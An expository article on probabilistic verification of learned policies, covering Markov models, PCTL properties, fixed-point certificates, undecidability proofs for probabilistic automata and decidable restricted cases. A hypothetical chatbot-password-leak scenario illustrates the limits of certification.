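# Decidable cases of probabilistic verification for certifying learned policies

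## Stochastic policies, Markov models and what a certificate says

Probabilistic verification is the branch of computer science that proves how likely a system is to behave in a specified way. A typical claim is that the chance of a controller ever reaching an unsafe state is below 1 in 1,000. The earliest work dates from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to check randomised programs that were hard to reason about by hand. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique's later spread to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and mobile robots.

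In most of those applications, people designed the system and could explain each part of it. A learned policy comes from training, usually as a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its weights. This makes a proof more desirable but also harder to get. The difficulty depends largely on how one models the policy's environment, and under some modelling choices no algorithm can solve the verification problem.

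### Policies, chains and decision processes

A policy is a rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on the situation. Neural networks suit stochastic policies because they typically output a probability for every available action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that always take the action with the highest probability, which makes them deterministic even though their networks output probabilities. The review also distinguishes feed-forward networks, which react only to the current input, from recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier inputs.

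The environment also needs a model. The simplest is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state.

A hypothetical delivery robot has three states: working, unsafe and finished. Once it is unsafe or finished, it stays that way. While working, it can move carefully or fast.

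| Action | Keeps working | Becomes unsafe | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Fast | 0.96 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

This MDP has no single probability of ending up unsafe, because the table leaves open how often the robot goes fast. Now fix a policy, say one that tosses a fair coin at every step. The chance of still working after one step is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.97. In the same way the chance of becoming unsafe comes to 0.01 and the chance of finishing to 0.02. The choice has disappeared into the averages, and what remains is a Markov chain. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the general rule as

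T_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. The formula does not depend on the size of the network. One only has to query the network in each state the policy can reach and record the probabilities it returns.

Gross and Spieker's method requires discrete states and actions, though, and a policy without memory. It can still handle a policy with finite memory if one counts the memory as part of the state, but this makes the chain larger. For a recurrent network, whose memory is a long list of decimal numbers, the chain is usually too large to be practical.

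In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives a signal instead of the state, and several states may produce the same signal. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes a robot that moves on a six-cell grid and cannot tell two of the cells apart. The robot has no chance of reaching its goal while avoiding a hazard if it always makes the same move when it receives the ambiguous signal, but it has some chance if it goes east twice and then south, because repeating the move east makes it more likely to be where it needs to be.

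To find the highest or lowest probability of reaching a target in an ordinary MDP, it is enough to consider deterministic policies without memory, and there are finitely many of those. In a POMDP, the best action can depend on the history, so the candidate policies form an infinite set. In the extreme case, the policy receives no information about the state and is just a sequence of actions, which is the setting of probabilistic automata.

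### Writing the property down

Once the model is fixed, we still have to define "safe", usually in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). PCTL builds statements about whole runs of the system from labels on states, such as "unsafe". F means "eventually", G means "always", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A number attached to F, G or U limits the number of steps, and the P in front bounds the probability that the statement holds.

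For the coin-tossing robot, consider first the chance of an unsafe state within 10 steps. To become unsafe at exactly the third step, the robot must keep working twice and then fail, which has probability 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.01. Adding up the ten possible moments of failure gives

0.01 × (1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97⁹) = (1 − 0.97¹⁰) / 3 ≈ 0.088

Without a time limit, the sum has infinitely many terms, but we can find its value by solving an equation. Let x be the probability that a working robot ever becomes unsafe. After one step, the robot is still working with probability 0.97, has become unsafe with probability 0.01, or has finished with probability 0.02. If it is still working, its probability of ever becoming unsafe is again x, so x = 0.97x + 0.01, which gives x = 1/3.

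The same two methods work for any finite Markov chain. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) explains that checking a bounded until property amounts to raising the matrix of transition probabilities to a power, and checking an unbounded one amounts to solving a system of linear equations.

| Formula | In words | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| P≤0.1 [ F≤10 unsafe ] | The chance of reaching an unsafe state within 10 steps is at most 0.1 | True (0.088) |
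| P≤0.1 [ F unsafe ] | The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1 | False (1/3) |
| P≥0.9 [ G≤10 ¬unsafe ] | The robot avoids unsafe states for 10 steps with probability at least 0.9 | True (0.912) |
| P=? [ ¬unsafe U≤10 finished ] | How likely is the robot to finish within 10 steps without becoming unsafe first? | 0.175 |
| P≥1 [ F (unsafe ∨ finished) ] | With probability 1 the robot eventually stops working | True |

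Formulas with F are reachability properties, and formulas of the form "always not unsafe" are safety properties. A property's horizon is the number of steps over which it has to hold. The horizon matters here because the robot's risk stays within a limit of 0.1 over 10 steps but is about 0.32 over 100 steps.

Most entries in the table are threshold questions, which have a yes or no answer. The answer to an approximation question is the probability itself, to within a stated error, and this may not settle the threshold question. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game that the players win with probability 0.6314 if they play as well as possible. With the required precision loosened to 0.1, the calculation returned 0.5815, which is within the allowed error but doesn't show whether the probability is above 0.6. A smaller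 error would settle that case, but if the true probability is exactly at the threshold, no approximation will settle it, however small the error.

The final entry is a question about probability 1. Its answer often stays the same when the numbers in the model are wrong. For example, if the robot's 0.97 is changed to 0.99, it still stops eventually with probability 1. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give this robustness as a reason to study such questions in their own right. Such questions are less useful as a safety standard for stochastic policies. Many networks give every action a nonzero probability, so a requirement of safety with probability 1 fails if a bad action is available in any state the system can reach.

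### Decidable, semi-decidable, intractable

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers all of them correctly and always stops. The methods just described decide whether a given finite Markov chain with rational probabilities satisfies a given PCTL formula. They require the chain to be both given and finite. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that the question of whether some Markov chain satisfies a given formula is highly undecidable. This question uses the same logic, but there is no particular chain to calculate with.

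A question is semi-decidable if an algorithm is sure to find a "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Suppose a robot has no sensors, and someone wants a list of moves that takes it to its goal with probability above 0.9. A program can try every list of one move, then every list of two, and so on, computing the chance of success for each. It will eventually find a good list if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever because, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out, there are infinitely many probability distributions over a finite set of states.

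Certification requires a proof that the system is safe, which this search can't provide. If the goal is an accident and the list of moves is an attacker's inputs, the search can only prove that a system is unsafe.

An intractable question is decidable, but the computation needed to answer it grows beyond what is practical. If the sensorless robot is limited to 20 moves, with 10 options for each, the search must end after at most 10²⁰ lists. Cleverer methods avoid some of this work, but probably not all of it. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) builds on a proof that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether some policy in a POMDP can be certain to avoid every penalized move over a number of steps no larger than the number of states. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Most computer scientists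 expect such problems to need exponential time in the worst case.

### What fixes the difficulty of a check

Whether a check is decidable depends largely on who chooses the inputs, what they can see, how long the system runs, and whether the model is known or has to be estimated from data.

If chance alone supplies the inputs, fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain, and there is one probability to compute. If a user or an opponent supplies them, a guarantee has to cover everything that person might do. For example, if the robot's customer chooses between careful and fast, always choosing careful gives a 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25 risk of reaching an unsafe state, and always choosing fast gives 0.015 / 0.04 = 0.375. The coin-tossing policy therefore meets a limit of 0.35, but the customer can exceed it. Checking all possible choices is still feasible when the chooser sees the state. For simple reachability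 properties, it takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's 2021 review. However, a system described by 50 yes-or-no features can have 2⁵⁰ states.

The check is harder when the chooser sees less, even though such a chooser is weaker. Volk and colleagues' tutorial has a version of the board game in which somebody secretly removes fruit before play begins. Players win with probability at most 0.666 if they can see what is left and 0.660 if they cannot, and the second number took significantly longer to compute. For POMDPs in general, the unbounded version of the question is undecidable.

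If an upper bound on harm is enough, one can assume that the attacker sees everything and solve the easier MDP. This bound also covers attackers who see less, although it may exceed the threshold even when the harm they can cause does not.

The number of steps a policy runs matters most when the state is hidden. On a finite Markov chain, the 10-step risk and the unlimited risk each took a line of arithmetic. In a POMDP, limiting the number of steps can turn a problem that no algorithm solves into one that is solvable but takes a lot of computation. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* shows this for total reward, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The threshold problem is decidable over a finite horizon for the four risk measures in the paper, but undecidable over an infinite horizon.

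All of this assumes known transition probabilities. In practice they are often estimated from data, and small errors in them can produce large errors in the results. Suppose the robot's chance of becoming unsafe at each step is somewhere between 0.008 and 0.012, with the chance of continuing still at 0.97. The risk over unlimited time is then anywhere from 0.27 to 0.40. In the board game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary by up to 1/36 from 1/6, and the players' best winning chance ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. This effect was much larger than that of the players' strategy.

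Statistical model checking instead estimates the probability of the property itself from simulated runs. In their 2025 overview, Kwiatkowska et al. find it particularly well suited to Markov chains and finite horizons, where there are no nondeterministic choices to resolve and every run ends.

### Certificates

A certificate is an object that a checker can verify and that implies the claimed property. Its appeal is that checking can be far simpler than finding. For the robot, someone might hand over three numbers as upper bounds on the chance of ever becoming unsafe: 1 from the unsafe state, 0 from the finished state and 0.34 from the working state. To check them, take one step from each state and average the bounds over the places where the robot may land. From "working" the average is

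0.97 × 0.34 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.3398

This is no more than 0.34, and the other two states pass trivially because the robot never leaves them. This completes the check, which is valid by induction on the number of steps. The three numbers are upper bounds on the risk within zero steps. If they are upper bounds for n steps, the averages are upper bounds for n + 1 steps, and so are the original numbers, because the averages never exceed them. The bounds therefore hold for every n, and so without a time limit. A claim of 0.33 fails because the average is 0.3301.

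Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for arbitrary finite MDPs in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. Because verification software can contain bugs, unsound shortcuts, rounding errors and faulty third-party libraries, they checked the theory with a proof assistant and generated a small checker that is proved correct. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to combinations of more complicated properties, with certificates for violations as well as successes.

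None of these methods checks whether the probabilities 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02 are correct. Every certificate is relative to a model and a property, and the checker takes both as given. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker warn in their survey chapter, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, that verification results are "only as reliable as the model itself", and that probabilities may be difficult to measure accurately. If the robot's true chance of becoming unsafe is 0.012 per step, the bound of 0.34 does not hold for the robot, even though the proof is correct.

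The property can likewise differ from what its author intended. If whoever labelled the states forgot to mark dropping a parcel on someone's foot as unsafe, a run that ends that way counts as finished, and the certificate remains valid.

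## Why the gap problem for probabilistic automata is undecidable

A probabilistic automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter and moves at random after each letter. Whoever writes the word gets no information about the state, so they must fix the whole word in advance. This is one of the simplest kinds of POMDP, and basic safety questions about it are already undecidable.

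### Words, thresholds and gaps

An automaton with d states has one d × d matrix M(σ) for each letter σ. Row i of the matrix lists the probabilities of moving from state i to each state when the machine reads σ. The entries of every row add up to 1, which makes the matrix "stochastic". A starting distribution π gives the probability of beginning in each state, and a vector f has a 1 for every accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The automaton accepts the word σ₁σ₂…σₘ with probability

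π · M(σ₁) · M(σ₂) · … · M(σₘ) · f

For any particular word, this is ordinary matrix multiplication. The trouble comes from having infinitely many words.

Even a two-state probabilistic automaton can record the digits of its input in its acceptance probability. Suppose the states are off and on, the automaton starts off, "on" is the accepting state, and the letters are 0 and 1. At each letter the automaton tosses a fair coin. On heads it stays as it is, and on tails it switches off for a 0 and on for a 1. It is on with probability 1/2 after the word 1, 3/4 after 11, and 3/8 after 110. In binary, 3/8 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the word 110 written backwards, as they are for every word.

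The machine has only two states, on and off, so without coin flips it could store only one bit. The probability that it is on, however, encodes the entire word, however long the word is. The undecidability proofs rely on this encoding.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether an automaton accepts any word with probability above a threshold λ. For the two-state machine and λ = 0.9, the answer is yes, because the machine accepts 1111 with probability 15/16. But no algorithm can decide the problem for all automata, for any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1. The same is true if a word only has to reach λ rather than exceed it.

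The gap problem is also undecidable, for every ε below 1/2. In this problem, the algorithm is promised that either some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2 + ε or no word has one above 1/2, and it must decide which. On automata that break the promise, it may answer anything or run forever. The promise removes the borderline cases, so they can't be the only cause of undecidability. Finite Markov chains are different, because a close enough approximation settles every threshold question unless the true probability lies exactly on the threshold.

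### Who proved it

Michael Rabin began the study of probabilistic automata in 1963. Most later papers credit the undecidability of emptiness to a 1971 monograph by Azaria Paz, but Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces it to a 1969 proof by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda. Paz condensed their proof and credited them in the notes at the end of a chapter, which few readers seem to have noticed. In 1981 Volker Claus published another proof, using integer matrices. Vincent Blondel and Vincent Canterini obtained the same results as Claus in 2003, apparently without knowing of his work.

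The gap version has a separate origin. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, Lipton (2009) recalls a visit to Madison, where Anne Condon asked him about two stochastic matrices that one may multiply together in any order and as often as one likes. She asked whether an algorithm can distinguish the case where some product raises a certain probability above 2/3 from the case where every product keeps it below 1/3. Lipton first guessed that an algorithm could, because he had worked on similar problems that were decidable. Then he read a paper by Rūsiņš Freivalds on automata that can reread their input, and saw how to prove that no algorithm can. The proof became an auxiliary result in Condon and Lipton (1989), *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, which is about what a verifier with very little memory can check.

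### Writing word pairs into matrices

The Nasu–Honda line of proofs starts from the Post Correspondence Problem. An instance is a list of word pairs, which one can picture as dominoes with one word on top and another below. The task is to lay dominoes side by side, with repeats allowed, so that the top row and the bottom row spell the same word. Take these two:

| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
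| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

Domino 1 followed by domino 2 spells "aba" in both rows, so this list has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every list whether a solution exists. Roughly, one can design the dominoes so that the rows match only if they spell out a complete run of a given computer program. An algorithm for dominoes would then decide which programs halt.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) turns a list of dominoes into an automaton with one letter per domino, so a word is a sequence of dominoes. The acceptance probability must exceed the threshold exactly when the top and bottom rows of the sequence match.

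To get there, Rote writes the rows as numbers. The letter a becomes the digits 11 and b becomes 12, and a decimal point goes in front, so that "ab" becomes 0.1112. Write v for the digits of the top row, |v| for how many there are, and 0.v for the resulting number. Joining two words v₁ and v₂ then follows a simple rule:

0.v₁v₂ = 0.v₁ + 10^(−|v₁|) × 0.v₂

For "ab" this gives 0.11 + 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.1112. Matrix multiplication can do the same calculation. We assign v the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.v, 10^(−|v|)). The matrix of v₁ times the matrix of v₂ has lower left entry 0.v₁ + 10^(−|v₁|) × 0.v₂ and lower right entry 10^(−(|v₁| + |v₂|)), so the product is the matrix of the joined word v₁v₂.

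Rote's actual matrices A(v, w) are 6 × 6, because they keep track of the top row v and the bottom row w at once, together with the squares of 0.v and 0.w and their product. They obey the same multiplicative law:

A(v₁, w₁) · A(v₂, w₂) = A(v₁v₂, w₁w₂)

So the matrix product for a sequence of dominoes contains the numbers for the two complete rows. The squares are there because (0.v − 0.w)² is zero if the rows match and positive if they don't, and multiplying it out gives (0.v)² + (0.w)² − 2 × 0.v × 0.w. A suitable starting vector combines these entries into the test value

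10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²

which is positive exactly when v = w.

| Top row v | Bottom row w | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | +0.00000101 |
| 11 | 12 | −0.000099 |
| 11 | 1112 | −0.00000043 |
| 111211 | 111211 | +0.0000000000000101 |

In the first line the difference is zero, so only 10⁻⁴/99 remains. In the second, the rows differ by 0.01, and the square of that, 10⁻⁴, is much larger than the small positive term. The third line is domino 1 alone, and the last is the solution "aba".

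Without the positive term, matching rows would score exactly 0, which does not exceed a threshold of 0. The term must also be small enough that rows that nearly match still score below 0. The closest mismatch occurs when the bottom row agrees with the whole top row and then continues with one more 11. The two numbers then differ by 0.11 × 10^(−|v|), whose square is 0.0121 × 10^(−2|v|). Since 1/99 is 0.0101…, which is less than 0.0121, the test value is still slightly negative.

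These matrices are not yet stochastic, and the starting vector has negative entries. Rote first changes coordinates and adds a seventh state so that all rows and columns add up to 1. He then replaces each matrix C by

D = 0.99 × J + 0.01 × C

where J is the matrix that sends every state to a uniformly random one. All entries of D are positive, so D is a genuine transition matrix. When one multiplies m such matrices and expands the product, every term that contains a J cancels, because the entries of the starting vector add up to 0. What survives is the old test value times 0.01ᵐ, with its sign intact. Finally, Rote adds 2 to each of the seven entries of the starting vector and divides by 14. This makes it a probability distribution and moves the threshold from 0 to 1/7.

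The result is an honest automaton with seven states. A sequence of m dominoes with test value t has acceptance probability

1/7 + 0.01ᵐ × t/14

so an algorithm for emptiness would solve the Post Correspondence Problem. (The empty sequence also passes the test, but Rote gets rid of it by building the first domino into the starting distribution.)

### From a tiny margin to a gap

For the solution "aba", m is 2 and t is about 10⁻¹⁴, so the acceptance probability exceeds 1/7 by roughly 7 × 10⁻²⁰. For longer solutions the difference is even smaller, since every extra pair of digits divides t by 10,000. So far, the proof rules out only algorithms that can detect arbitrarily small differences, so it does not show that the gap problem is undecidable.

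Rote closes this hole with a technique that Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj introduced in 2010 and Nathanaël Fijalkow later simplified. It takes any automaton A and builds a larger automaton B in which a small excess over the threshold becomes an almost certain acceptance. Suppose A's threshold is 1/2. (A threshold of 1/7 can be moved there by adjusting how likely each final state is to count as accepting.)

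B reads its input in rounds. Each round consists of any number of words for A, with one marker after each word and another marker at the end of the round. B begins each round by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p.

- After heads, B simulates A on all the words and accepts for good if A accepts every one of them.
- After tails, B does the same but rejects for good if A rejects every one of them.
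- If A's results are mixed, or go the wrong way for the coin, B moves on to the next round. An input that runs out before B has decided counts as rejected.

If A accepts the words u₁, …, uₙ with probabilities φ(u₁), …, φ(uₙ), the chances of a final decision in this round are

P(accept) = p × φ(u₁) × … × φ(uₙ)

P(reject) = (1 − p) × (1 − φ(u₁)) × … × (1 − φ(uₙ))

Suppose A accepts no word with probability above 1/2. Then each φ is at most 1 − φ, so in every round the odds of acceptance against rejection are at most p to 1 − p. This bound holds for any choice of rounds, so B accepts every input with probability at most p.

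Now suppose A accepts some word u with probability 0.51. Each copy of u in a round multiplies the odds of acceptance over rejection by 0.51/0.49. With p = 1/2 and 100 copies, acceptance is about 55 times as likely as rejection, and adding copies raises this ratio without limit. The chance that B decides anything in such a round is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, but the input can contain enough rounds to make a decision almost certain. B therefore accepts some inputs with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

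With p = 1/2, this proves that the gap problem is undecidable for every ε below 1/2. With p = 0.001, either the automaton accepts every input with probability at most 0.1%, or it accepts some inputs with probability arbitrarily close to 100%, and no algorithm can always tell which. So no algorithm can approximate the highest acceptance probability, even to within 0.4.

If A has d states, B needs 2d + 3. Rote starts from a six-state variant of his automaton and gets a gap with a 15-state automaton over six letters.

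### A proof that has the gap built in

Condon and Lipton's proof uses counter machines, with no intermediate step that involves tiny margins. A counter machine is a simple computer with a finite program and two counters that go up or down by one. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two counters are enough to run any program. The automaton's input is supposed to be a complete record of a halting run, with each counter value written as a string of that many identical symbols. A finite automaton can check that the record has the right format and follows the program, but not that a counter's value carries over correctly from one step to the next, because the values may be larger than anything it can store.

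A probabilistic automaton can use coin tosses to compare the lengths of a string of a's and a string of b's, though very unreliably. In Rote's presentation, the automaton runs a contest between two players, "Different" and "Same". Different has a red coin, tossed twice for every a, and an orange coin, tossed twice for every b. Same has a blue coin and a green coin, each tossed once for every symbol. A player scores if at least one of their coins lands heads on every toss and neither of the opponent's coins does.

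If the two strings have equal length, all four coins get the same number of tosses, so Same and Different are equally likely to score. With 10 a's and 22 b's, the red coin gets only 20 tosses, while the blue and green coins get 32 each. Different then has a perfect coin with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, against at most 2⁻³¹ for Same, so Different is at least 2,048 times as likely to score. The automaton also tracks the difference in length modulo 12, which detects every difference that is not a multiple of 12. A difference of 12, as in this example, is therefore the hardest remaining case.

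The automaton runs one contest for each pair of values that has to match. It counts the whole record as correct if Same wins every contest, and as incorrect if Different wins every contest. On nearly every pass through the record neither happens, so the input has to repeat the record an enormous number of times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict and rejects after ten "incorrect" ones. For a genuine record, the two verdicts are equally likely, so the first ten are all "incorrect" with probability 1/1,024. If the program never halts, every record is a fake, and a "correct" verdict comes before the tenth "incorrect" one with probability of about 0.5% at most. So the automaton accepts some input with probability above 0.99 if the program halts, and otherwise rejects every input with probability at least 0.99.

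Lipton explains the contest's unusual design. Freivalds had used a plain race between the a's and the b's, which works if the machine can reread the same tape. A one-way automaton has to rely on fresh copies, and a malicious author could make the a's longer in one copy and the b's longer in the next, so that neither side pulls ahead. The four-coin contest avoids this by favouring Different whichever string is longer.

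Rote estimates that a run of m steps must be repeated about 5 × 4^(m²) times, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ times for ten steps.

In both proofs, the promise restricts only the highest acceptance probability over all words. A word with slightly too few repetitions can still have an acceptance probability near 1/2. Such words are unavoidable, because an automaton whose acceptance probabilities all avoid some interval around the threshold recognises only a language that a deterministic finite automaton could also recognise (Rabin, 1963).

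### One automaton, many starting points

A problem is undecidable when no single program answers every question in it correctly. This can happen only if the problem contains infinitely many questions, because for one automaton with one starting distribution, some trivial program prints the right answer. One might hope that undecidability also requires the family to include ever larger and stranger automata.

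Rote's strongest result shows that emptiness at the threshold 1/7 is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with seven states, where only the starting distribution varies. The automaton's alphabet has six letters according to the theorem and its proof, although the abstract gives five.

Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues constructed a family of seven-domino lists for which it is undecidable whether a solution exists, and in which every solution begins with the same domino. According to a later paper, all the words can stay fixed across these lists except one, which is on this first domino. Rote multiplies the first domino's matrix into the starting distribution and drops its letter, so the six remaining matrices are fixed and only the starting distribution varies.

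Every transition in this automaton has positive probability, so emptiness remains undecidable even under that restriction. This is relevant to learned policies because neural network policies also tend to give every action some chance. With only two letters, the construction needs 28 states. Claus showed that emptiness is decidable for automata with two states, and Rote leaves the cases from three to six states open. In the gap version, the transitions are not fixed, because those of the amplified automaton B depend on the starting distribution of A and so change from one question to the next.

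### Scripts against a policy with hidden memory

As an example of a learned policy, suppose a chatbot's memory is always in one of 15 hidden states. A user chooses each message from six options, and each message changes the state at random. In one of the states, the chatbot has leaked a password. The user writes the whole script of messages in advance and sees no replies. Is there a script that makes a leak more likely than not?

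This is the gap problem, where the word is a script written by an attacker. Even with a guarantee that either every script has at most a 0.1% chance of success or some script has nearly a 100% chance, no algorithm can always determine which is true.

As with the sensorless robot, trying scripts one by one will eventually find a dangerous one if it exists, but this search never confirms that a chatbot is safe. No method can confirm every safe chatbot. If one could, running it alongside the search would always eventually give the right answer, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable.

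The same argument limits certificates. Suppose there were a format in which every safe chatbot had a certificate, no unsafe one did, and a program could check any candidate. Then one could go through all possible texts until a valid certificate turned up. So any sound format must leave some safe systems without a certificate, including systems that are safe by the enormous margin in the example. There is also no formula for calculating, from the size of the system, a length beyond which one can stop looking for dangerous scripts, because it would make the search finite.

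Assuming an attacker who sees everything still gives a valid upper bound on the probability of success, but for Rote's amplified automaton that bound is useless because it is 1 in both the safe and unsafe cases. An attacker who could see B's state would know how the coin had landed. After heads, they would close the round immediately, with no words in it, and win. After tails, they would keep sending letters until A was in an accepting state, then end the word there to get another round.

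### Planning and POMDPs

The word can also come from a planner instead of an adversary. If the letters are a robot's actions and the accepting states are its goals, a word is a plan that the robot carries out without observing the results. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, used this translation to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a planning problem has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. The gap problem is also undecidable for planning, so no algorithm can approximate the best chance of success for every planning problem.

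They extended the result to the existence of good policies in POMDPs that run without a time limit, whether one scores a policy by its total reward, average reward or success in avoiding certain states. For the last criterion, which is closest to safety, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy exists that keeps such a system out of its bad states with high enough probability. The longer journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), attributes the undecidability to two features of these problems, a horizon that is infinite or has no fixed end and information about the state that is only probabilistic.

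The problem is undecidable only if an opponent chooses the inputs without seeing the state and can send any number of them. Many verification tasks don't meet both conditions. If the model is finite and known and chance supplies all the inputs, a fixed policy produces a Markov chain that one can check, even if the policy is stochastic and a neural network computes it. Checking is also possible if the opponent sees the state, or if it doesn't but can send only a limited number of inputs. Some restrictions on the automaton itself also make the problem decidable.

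The theorem matters somewhat less in practice if the number of messages is limited. Nobody will send a chatbot 10³⁰ rounds of messages, and a guarantee for the first million messages would satisfy most people, although checking every script of that length is still infeasible. The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular system is hard to verify. Many automata have an obvious bound on their acceptance probability, for example when the accepting state can't be reached from the start.

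### Recurrent networks with exact arithmetic

The model also has to be finite, and a recurrent neural network can break this condition even without an attacker. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied networks that generate text one token at a time, giving a probability at each step to every possible next token and to a symbol that ends the text. They call a network consistent if the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1, which means the network is certain to stop eventually. They proved that consistency is undecidable.

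This theorem is separate from the ones about automata. It assumes a network with a single recurrent layer, ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with 0), rational weights, exact arithmetic, and a softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. Because the arithmetic is exact, a neuron can hold a number with any number of digits, and a few neurons can serve as a computer's memory.

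The core of the construction is a small network with one ordinary token, "a", and the stop symbol. One neuron counts the steps. As long as nothing else happens, the score for "a" rises with the count and the score for stopping falls, so the chance of stopping after t further tokens is

1 / (1 + e^(2(t+1)))

The probability of stopping is about 12% at the first opportunity, 2% at the second and 0.2% at the third. The total over all opportunities is less than 15%, so the network most likely never stops. But if another part of the network ever sends a certain signal, the value of a further neuron starts to grow by 3 at every step and is added to the score for stopping. That score soon overtakes the score for continuing, and the network stops with probability 1. If the other part of the network simulates a computer program and sends the signal when the program halts, then whether the network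 is consistent depends on whether the program halts.

Chen and colleagues proved similar results for other practical questions, such as whether two networks assign the same probabilities to all texts. Finding the most probable text is undecidable in general but becomes decidable if the network is known to be consistent. One can then list texts and add up their probabilities until the remaining probability is smaller than that of the most probable text found so far. However, the most probable text can be longer than any computable bound. For texts of polynomial length, the problem is NP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm solves it in every case.

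Real networks round their numbers to a fixed precision, usually 16 or 32 bits, so a network with a fixed number of neurons has finitely many internal states and the proof does not apply to it. A network of a thousand neurons with 16 bits each can still have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states.

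## Restricted automata and partially observed models that can be decided

The undecidability proofs rely on words of unlimited length in which late events still matter, as in the many rounds of Rote's amplified automaton. Most of the decidable cases rule out such words, so examining a finite part of the model is enough to answer the question, exactly or to within a small error.

### Limiting the number of steps

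The simplest restriction is to cap the length of the word, which leaves finitely many words to try. The problem's computational complexity then depends on what the controller observes. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard results that the finite-horizon problem is NP-complete if the controller observes nothing (a "blind" MDP) and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Both results assume that the horizon is not much larger than the model.

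A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. In the blind case, the word is the proof, because multiplying the matrices confirms its probability. With signals, a plan has to cover every sequence of signals that might arrive, which takes about a million decisions for two possible signals and 20 steps.

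When the question is whether an attacker has a dangerous script, "yes" means that the system is unsafe. Such a script is a short proof of danger, but most computer scientists expect that some safe systems have no short proof of safety, even when safety only has to hold for a limited number of steps.

A cap can also follow from the model. Suppose a chat session ends with probability at least 1% after each message, whatever the user writes. The chance that it outlasts 459 messages is then at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just below 0.01, so the best script of up to 459 messages is within 0.01 of the best script of any length. With six possible messages at each step, there are still about 10³⁵⁷ scripts. The same reasoning applies to discounted rewards, where each step counts for less than the one before by a constant factor. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow,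 Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best discounted value can be approximated in every POMDP.

### Counting accepting runs

A run is a path that an automaton may take through its states while reading a word. The ambiguity of an automaton is the number of accepting runs a word can have. Ambiguity depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

A probabilistic automaton can model a machine that breaks with probability 1/2 at each letter a and freezes in its current condition at the letter b. The word aaab has one accepting run, with probability 1/8, if "working" is the accepting state, but three if "broken" is, because the machine may break at any of the a's. *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar pair of automata to illustrate the difference between an unambiguous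 automaton and a linearly ambiguous one, whose number of accepting runs grows in proportion to the length of the word.

The two-state machine that recorded binary digits is exponentially ambiguous. The word 10 takes it from off back to off in two ways, by staying off throughout or by switching on and off again, and every further 10 at least doubles the number of such runs. In general, an automaton is polynomially ambiguous unless some word leads from a state back to the same state by two different runs. An algorithm can check for such a word in polynomial time.

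| Accepting runs per word | Emptiness | Gap problem |
|---|---|---|
| At most a fixed number | Decidable | Decidable |
| Polynomial in the length of the word | Undecidable, even if linear | Decidable |
| Exponential in the length of the word | Undecidable | Undecidable |

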